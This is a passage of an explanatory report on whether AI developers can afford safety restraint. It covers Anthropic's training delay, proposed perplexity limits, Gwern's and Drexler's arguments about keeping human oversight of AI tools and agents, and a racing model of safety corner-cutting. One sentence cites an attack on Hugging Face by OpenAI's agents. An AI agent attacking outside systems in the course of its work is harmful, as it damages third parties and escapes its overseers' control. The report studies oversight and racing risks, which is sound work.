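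The public warnings were easy to find. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* described an Anthropic researcher who quit because frontier developers were "gambling with our lives", and a colleague who put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10%. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for the industry to slow down. Investors still bought $81 billion of shares two months later. They may have agreed with Amodei, or doubted that the industry would slow down. Their purchase shows only that his call did not prevent a very large offering.

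### The six-week delay and the share price

On November 30, eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The delay applies to pretraining, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic moved the planned start from November to January, according to Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. The company will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones.

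Amodei wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to copy it. He said no particular incident had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that more than 100 employees were moving to safety work. These may include some of the engineers who had moved earlier in the autumn.

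This is the clearest case of Anthropic restraining itself since it dropped its promise to pause. It delayed training the model, though no regulator forced it to. But Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported only that the delay would last until "at least January". If Anthropic has set a test that the safeguards must pass first, the test is less visible than Kodiak's readiness score. The company also had its reputation to consider, since AI safety advocates who had once been close allies were increasingly criticizing it.

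The shares rose on the news, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. This is the nearest thing to a measured response to restraint by either company. To use it as evidence, an economist would first subtract the change that would probably have happened anyway:

effect of the news = actual change − change expected without the news

If, to use invented numbers, the shares rose 6% on a day when similar companies rose 2%, the news would account for about 4 points. But if the shares often move 5% in a day for no clear reason, 4 points could easily be chance. Anthropic's shares had traded for only six days before the announcement, too few to establish what was normal. They had already fallen at least 14%, from 17% above the offer price to below it. By December 4 they were about 45% above the offer price, Fortune reported, or roughly $120.

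Investors also had other news to consider besides the delay. In the same essay, Amodei asked Congress for rules that would bind Anthropic's competitors too, and OpenAI endorsed limits on AI a few hours later. Investors might have welcomed the prospect of everyone slowing down, which would hurt Anthropic far less than slowing down alone. They might also have taken the delay as a sign that the next model would be very powerful.

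The delay may simply have been too short to matter much. In the earlier example, a venture fund discounted future money by 20% a year. At that rate, a business that starts 42 days late keeps this share of its value:

1 / 1.2^(42/365) = 97.9%

The loss is about 2%, even if the company's whole value depends on the next model. Anthropic can keep selling its existing models, so its loss should be smaller, unless customers leave for a rival's newer model. A 2% change would be almost impossible to detect in shares that had just risen and fallen so much. We therefore cannot infer from the price how investors would react to a delay of a year, or to a decision never to train the model.

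### Proposals for shared limits

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on November 30. In it, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a developer would have to show it had suitable safeguards before crossing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

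Altman and Brockman also wanted common standards so that more cautious companies would not fall behind, 凤凰网 reported. They did not explain who would enforce the standards or propose a role for government. Amodei went further, calling for mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and a ban on training or deploying models above certain capability levels unless safety had improved to match. President Trump had told reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

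The main candidate for a shared yardstick is perplexity, which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had put forward a week earlier. It measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. The model reads a passage one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives a probability to every token that might come next. The calculation uses the probability it gave to the token that actually did:

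loss = average of −ln(probability of the actual next token)

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a model gives the right token a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another. The losses are 0.69 and 2.08, which average 1.39, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would be a minimum perplexity that developers agree not to go below until they can show adequate safeguards.

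*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's own measurements. Pachocki acknowledged that this told competitors more about the company's position, but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it. The measurements used OpenAI's internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. Different developers' results are also hard to compare.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), where he published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures. He thinks loss is an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which teaches models much of their skill at science and programming. A developer could therefore stay within the limit while its models became much more capable, and the limit would push developers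 to rely more on reinforcement learning. Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game.

Ivanov has estimated how large that gap might be. He compared published reasoning models whose underlying pretrained models had the same perplexity, and found that their scores on a broad index of capabilities still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models. If this carried over to Anthropic and OpenAI, a year's worth of progress would take:

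1 / 0.52 = 1.9 years

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives a range of 35% to 75% and warns that the result may not generalize. Developers might also put more effort into reinforcement learning if a limit blocked the alternative, so he treats halving the speed as the most a limit could achieve.

Companies could keep improving their products under a limit of this kind, so it should worry investors less than a fixed cap, but it would also be less effective as a safety measure. No developer had adopted a binding perplexity limit by December 5, so investors had nothing definite to price. The proposals are better evidence of what the companies believe. Both companies asked for rules that would cover their competitors, which suggests they expect to fall behind if they hold back alone.

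### Safe Superintelligence

Investors have funded Safe Superintelligence even though it has no sales. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded the company in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They planned to release nothing until they had built a safe superintelligence, and said this would protect their work from short-term commercial pressure. Reuters reported that the company raised $1 billion that September at a valuation of $5 billion, when it had about ten employees. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that it had raised another $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion.

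Safe Superintelligence's valuation rose more than sixfold in seven months without a product. Daniel Gross left for Meta a few months later, and Ilya Sutskever took over as chief executive. In November 2025, Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the company might release something earlier than planned, partly because people need to see powerful AI to understand it. The company still had no product on sale at that point.

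Safe Superintelligence's investors accepted a long wait for revenue, and the company's promise was unusually strict while it lasted. But Sutskever was aiming for one of the most valuable products imaginable, not offering to build a less capable system. His record at OpenAI probably persuaded investors that he had a chance, much as the founders' history at Argo AI may have helped Stack AV. Safe Superintelligence asked its investors to accept only a delay, which in the earlier venture fund example took away far less of a company's value than a permanent cap on its size.

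## Whether the record of autonomy firms carries over to AI developers

Investors have so far tolerated restraint by AI developers, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses lasted only weeks, and Safe Superintelligence's investors were waiting for something enormous. Autonomy firms have a longer record. Anyone who wants to use it to predict what holding back would do to an AI developer has to argue roughly as follows:

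1. Outsiders cannot easily see how safe an autonomous vehicle is, so careful firms get little credit for their care.
2. Human oversight costs money, so a firm that keeps it has a more expensive product.
3. Rivals that accept fewer limits can advertise more capability, and investors pay for that.
4. AI developers are in the same position on all three points.
5. Therefore, an AI developer that holds back will lose customers and investors to rivals that do not.

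Even for vehicles, the first three premises are not equally well supported. Firms that relied on human control failed more often than firms that were cautious, and investors kept funding Aurora, Gatik and Waymo through long delays. The record is therefore a warning mainly to developers that promise to keep people in control permanently, and much less to those that only wait.

### What outsiders can see

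The premise about visibility is probably truer of AI than of vehicles. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, identifies customers, liability law and regulation as three outside pressures that make companies invest in safety. It argues that all three pressures are weaker for AI than for most products. Customers cannot inspect a complex model, and even its developer may not understand it well, because neural networks are hard to interpret and nobody can test every possible input.

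A developer of self-driving trucks can count crashes, though driving enough miles to prove much is expensive. An AI developer can't measure the worst failures this way, because they might happen only once. As Askell and colleagues point out, customers who wait to see what goes wrong may find out from an irreversible disaster.

A crash is also easier to trace to its cause than many of the harms AI might do. After the Cruise crash, everyone knew whose car it was, and engineers could establish what its software had got wrong. Some AI incidents are equally clear, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. But if people gradually stop trusting what they read online, thousands of users and several companies' models will have contributed, and a court could hardly make any one company pay. The victims may also never have been customers. A careless vehicle developer is therefore more likely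 than a careless AI developer to pay for the harm it does, which gives its investors a financial reason to value care.

Very large harms weaken liability in another way, because a company cannot lose more than it has. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer worth $500 billion runs a 1% risk of a disaster costing $10 trillion:

expected harm to everyone = 1% × $10 trillion = $100 billion

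expected loss to the company = 1% × $500 billion = $5 billion

If the owners of an AI developer worth $5 billion cared only about money, they would pay at most $5 billion to remove a danger that would cost the world $100 billion, because they can't lose more than the company is worth. A truck crash can also bankrupt a small self-driving developer, but the harm usually exceeds the company's assets by far less.

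Another difference is that self-driving firms need permits, which let California stop Cruise's driverless cars and keep Waymo's off its freeways. The rules apply to every operator in the state, so they limit what a reckless rival can gain. In AI model training, by contrast, Anthropic's chief executive was still asking Congress for mandatory tests in November 2026. Askell and colleagues warned that such rules would be difficult to write, because regulators would need detailed technical knowledge and companies could move to another country.

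They also consider why drug companies, which gain a lot by being first, do not all skimp on safety. Their most plausible explanation is that regulators, courts and customers make the companies bear more of the cost of their failures. By that reasoning, restraint should be harder to sustain in AI than in vehicles until AI developers face similar penalties.

### Tools that wait for approval

The premise about human oversight has a well-known counterpart in writing on AI. A "tool AI" only supplies answers, which a person reviews and acts on, whereas an "agent AI" takes actions itself. For safety, some researchers had proposed building only tool AIs. The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will displace tools.

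The first is economic. In any process with several steps, speeding up one step helps less and less as the others come to dominate, a rule called Amdahl's law. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI takes nine minutes to write a piece of software and a person takes one minute to approve it. Cutting out the person would save 10% of the time. If engineers then make the AI ten times faster, the job takes:

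0.9 minutes + 1 minute = 1.9 minutes

The person now accounts for 53% of the time, so the reward for removing the approval step has grown fivefold.

In the earlier freight example, by contrast, better software reduced the pressure to remove the last operator, because doing so would save less. A truck cannot exceed the speed limit however good its software is, so a person who helps occasionally hardly slows it down. Software agents have no such limit, so a customer who wants work done quickly loses time waiting for a person's approval, in addition to paying that person's wages. In this respect, AI developers face more pressure to remove people than most autonomy firms did.

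Gwern adds that people who only check a machine's work lose the skill to check it. In "advanced chess", where each player has a computer's help, people originally chose most of the moves. By around 2007, the human players' mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. The employees who tried Google's freeway system had a similar problem, although they lost attention rather than skill.

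The second reason is that agents may learn better, because they can choose what to try next. The Go-playing program AlphaGo first learned to predict human players' moves, then became superhuman by playing against itself. If agents generally do learn better, a developer that builds only tools gives up intelligence as well as speed. Gwern accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but writes that "the pressure will always be there."

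Developers have largely behaved as he predicted. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that the labs are making their systems more agentic because it makes business sense and users want it.

### Drexler's case for bounded services

Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, that there is no compelling reason to build one powerful, self-directed agent. Customers want services, such as driving a car or designing a spacecraft, and no single service needs every ability. Many systems with bounded tasks could together do anything a general agent could, as long as developing new services was one of those tasks. Engineers could test the systems separately and use some to check others.

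His example is an engineering design service. One system would discuss with the client what to build, and another would turn the conversation into technical specifications. Others would produce designs, simulate them and score the results, and the client would then choose. Human involvement adds value here because only the client knows what they want.

Drexler addresses the problem of speed by separating three kinds of human involvement. People who participate carry out a step in the process and can delay it. People who guide the process set its goals and judge its results, and people who monitor it watch for trouble and step in. Guidance and monitoring happen outside the main loop of research, so they need not slow it down. Drexler concedes that machines will take over decisions where seconds matter, as in missile defense and financial trading. He expects leaders to keep their authority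 over slower, strategic decisions, because a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options.

OpenAI's recent experience partly supports Drexler. Its new monitoring requires extra computing, but this costs much less than having a person approve every step. However, Drexler expected general ability to come from assembling specialist systems, and developers have instead built single models that do many different jobs. He also accepts that someone will probably build general agents unless others actively prevent it, and that bounded services would make such agents easier to build. His argument therefore shows that a developer could keep meaningful oversight at a tolerable cost, but not that a rival would do the same.

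### A race between two firms

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of what rivals do to each other's safety. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down:

score = capability − safety

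The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works with a probability equal to that team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad to it as a disaster.

Suppose firm A has a capability of 0.9, firm B has 0.6, both know this, and enmity is 0.5. If A takes every precaution, its score is −0.1. B can beat that with a safety level just under 0.7, which gives it nearly a 70% chance of success. That is better than the 0.5 it would get by letting A win safely, so B cuts corners. A then has to reduce its own safety until B no longer gains by undercutting it, which happens at:

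leader's safety = gap in capability / enmity = 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6

To win now, B would have to cut its safety level below 0.3, so winning would be worth less than 0.3 to it. Letting A win is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to B, so B stays behind and A wins, with a 40% chance of disaster. With a gap of 0.5 or more, A could have taken every precaution and still won. With a gap of 0.1, A's safety level would have been 0.2 and the chance of disaster 80%.

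The report's formulas also give the average risk when nobody knows in advance how capable the teams will be. In this table, each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
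| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Extra teams make every case in the table more dangerous. Knowledge also adds to the danger, because a team that does not know where it stands chooses one moderate level of safety, while a team that knows it is weak takes more risks, as does a leader that knows a rival is close behind. However, extra teams can reduce the risk if skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams gamble, and a weak team seldom wins in a large field.

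OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to publish measurements of how well their models predict text. The table shows that when two teams already know their own capabilities, sharing them does not raise the risk, and at moderate enmity it lowers it. But if capability could range from 0 to 2, which makes skill more important, sharing would raise the risk at full enmity from 33% to 42%. Publishing capabilities is therefore safest when it comes with an agreement about what to do next.

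This model has no investors. Its teams cut corners to stop a rival from winning, even if their own funding is secure, so a patient owner would not remove the danger. We can learn little about this kind of race from the autonomy record, because trucking has no single winner and a crash by one company mainly hurts that company's own business.

The model depends on a large reward for coming first, which Askell and colleagues doubt will always exist. A company that enters later can learn from the leader's research and face clearer regulations. Starsky's early lead in highway trucking did not save it, which supports their doubt. Askell and colleagues also note that AI development may have no finishing line, in which case companies will keep racing to stay ahead. Those companies would have more chances to build trust through repeated contact, but the leader could never safely relax.

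### What could make caution pay

Askell and colleagues treat responsible development as a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all were careful but each gains by hurrying. These invented payoffs, for one of two developers, have that structure:

| | Rival is careful | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 8 | 0 |
| Developer hurries | 10 | 3 |

Hurrying pays better whatever the rival does, so both hurry and get 3, although both could have had 8. Now suppose that fines and lawsuits cost a hasty developer 2.5 on average. Hurrying then brings in 7.5 or 0.5. If p is the developer's estimate of the chance that its rival will be careful, care pays when:

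8p > 7.5p + 0.5 × (1 − p)

which is true whenever p is above one half. The penalty does not need to make haste unprofitable in every case. It only needs to be large enough for a reasonable amount of trust to do the rest.

Askell and colleagues think five factors make cooperation more likely: trust, a large gain when everyone is careful, a small loss for a company that is careful alone, a small gain from exploiting a careful rival, and a heavy loss when everyone hurries. Liability and regulation affect the last two, while customers who pay more for safe products make care more profitable. In 2018 OpenAI tried to reduce the fear of racing by promising that if a safety-conscious project came close to building human-level AI before it did, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it.

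Companies can also regulate themselves, with mixed results. American nuclear operators run an institute that inspects plants and shares good practices, and observers generally rate it above a similar program in the chemical industry. Askell and colleagues suggest that this may be because a government regulator can monitor the nuclear program and impose real penalties. The limits that OpenAI proposed in November 2026 do not yet have such enforcement.

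### A general product and far more capital

So far, the comparison makes restraint look harder for AI developers than for vehicle firms, but AI developers have one large advantage in their range of products. An autonomy firm that restricted its system was usually restricting the only thing it had to sell. Locomation, for example, had nothing else to offer carriers while its convoy was unfinished. An AI developer that stops training a new model, or restricts one as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, still has its other models, which customers use for thousands of different jobs.

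That advantage shrinks if customers switch quickly to whichever model is best. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the document Anthropic published before going public, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. He also found that Anthropic would slow frontier development only if the whole industry did, and that it played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A month later it delayed a model on its own, so its practice was a little more cautious than the document implied. But the document still suggests what Anthropic thought investors wanted to read.

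The sums are also on a different scale. Aurora has raised roughly $5 billion in total. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before its listing, according to Mowshowitz, and its cash flow was $3.9 billion positive in the first half of 2026. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), it kept about $117 billion from the offering and a private sale alongside it. The cash on hand and these proceeds total about $248 billion, minus whatever Anthropic spent in between.

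However, Anthropic has promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing. If it paid evenly over ten years (a hypothetical schedule), the bill would be $80 billion a year, well above the $47 billion annual rate of revenue it reported in May. Anthropic signed these contracts on the assumption that it would keep growing. Some of its shareholders also profit from its spending. Broadcom, which supplies it with computing equipment, bought about $1 billion of its shares, and Google bought about $10 billion. If a long pause led Anthropic to buy less computing, these companies could lose sales and their Anthropic shares could fall in value.

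### The cost of a six-month pause

An invented example can separate the costs of a pause. A developer has $60 billion in cash, earns $4 billion a month and spends $5 billion. It stops training new models for six months but keeps paying its staff and honoring its computing contracts, so its spending does not fall. Rivals meanwhile release better models. The developer loses 5% of its original revenue in the first month, 10% in the second and so on, up to 30% in the sixth:

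net spending = 6 × ($5 billion − $4 billion) = $6 billion

revenue lost to rivals = (5% + 10% + 15% + 20% + 25% + 30%) × $4 billion = $4.2 billion

The pause therefore uses $10.2 billion of the developer's cash. If its rivals stop training for the same six months, customers have no newer model to switch to, so the second cost disappears.

| | Pauses alone | Rivals pause too |
|---|---|---|
| Net spending | $6 billion | $6 billion |
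| Revenue lost to rivals | $4.2 billion | $0 |
| Cash left | $49.8 billion | $54 billion |
| Monthly shortfall afterwards | $2.2 billion | $1 billion |
| Runway afterwards | 23 months | 54 months |

When the developer pauses alone, its remaining cash differs by less than a tenth, but its runway is more than halved. Most of the damage comes after the pause, because customers who left do not automatically return when training resumes. Within four months, the continuing loss of $1.2 billion a month exceeds the total the developer lost to rivals during the pause.

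A smaller developer, with the same income and spending but only $10 billion in cash, would run out of money in the sixth month if it paused alone. If its rivals paused too, it would still have $4 billion then, enough for another four months. This is why a company might sincerely want an industry-wide pause but refuse to pause first.

The 5% is only a guess, and the answer depends heavily on it. Some customers might stay because they trust a careful supplier or because switching is inconvenient. The developer could also use idle computers to serve customers or do safety research. But the example leaves out growth, and a developer whose sales were doubling every year would give up much more.

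At May's revenue rate, the same pattern of losses would cost Anthropic about $4.1 billion over six months, less than 2% of $248 billion. It could almost certainly afford that. A lasting loss of customers would be more dangerous, because it would leave Anthropic with computing bills that it had expected those customers to cover.

### Voting rights in place of a patient parent

Alphabet helped Waymo by paying its bills for years and by not forcing it to sell an unfinished product. Anthropic can pay its own bills from its cash for a while, and its founders designed its legal structure partly so that it would not be forced to sell an unfinished product.

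Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation allows it to pause but doesn't require it to. The company's outside lawyers explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that the board may also consider the interests of people the company affects. Axios expected some investors to discount the shares because of this status, which may make capital more expensive.

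The voting rights are more unusual. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes how three groups share control:

| Holder | Power | Financial stake in those shares |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
| A company that the seven founders own | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the other directors | None |
| Public shareholders | One vote per share | Full |

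Shareholders therefore cannot vote the founders out for delaying a model, however much money the delay costs them. Many strategic partners hold non-voting shares. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the trustees have backgrounds in areas such as AI safety and national security, and that they have no financial interest in the company so that they can balance the public's interests against the shareholders'.

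Critics have doubted for years that the trust could resist pressure. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a blog post from before the listing, said that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish it under terms that Anthropic had not published. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) still reported that a large enough majority of investors could end the arrangement. After reading the later filing, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which would gain real control only once enough founders had left. He thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, with no special focus on AI safety.

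For now, then, the founders' intentions matter more than the trustees'. This arrangement would protect a pause that the founders wanted, but it could not force one on them. The founders' intentions can also change. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on a forum for effective altruists, claims that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models. The company later released models that it described as advancing the frontier.

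OpenAI has a similar arrangement, in which a nonprofit foundation controls the company, and might try to loosen it. One observer told Fortune that if this structure made it hard to go public at a reasonable price, he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked state attorneys general to change the terms they had agreed to in October 2025.

A developer with secure voting control can still run short of money. Shareholders who dislike a pause can sell, and a lower share price makes it harder to raise capital and to keep employees who hold shares. Anthropic, with $248 billion, could ignore its share price for some time, but a developer with the same voting rules could not do so if it had only eight months of cash, like Kodiak.
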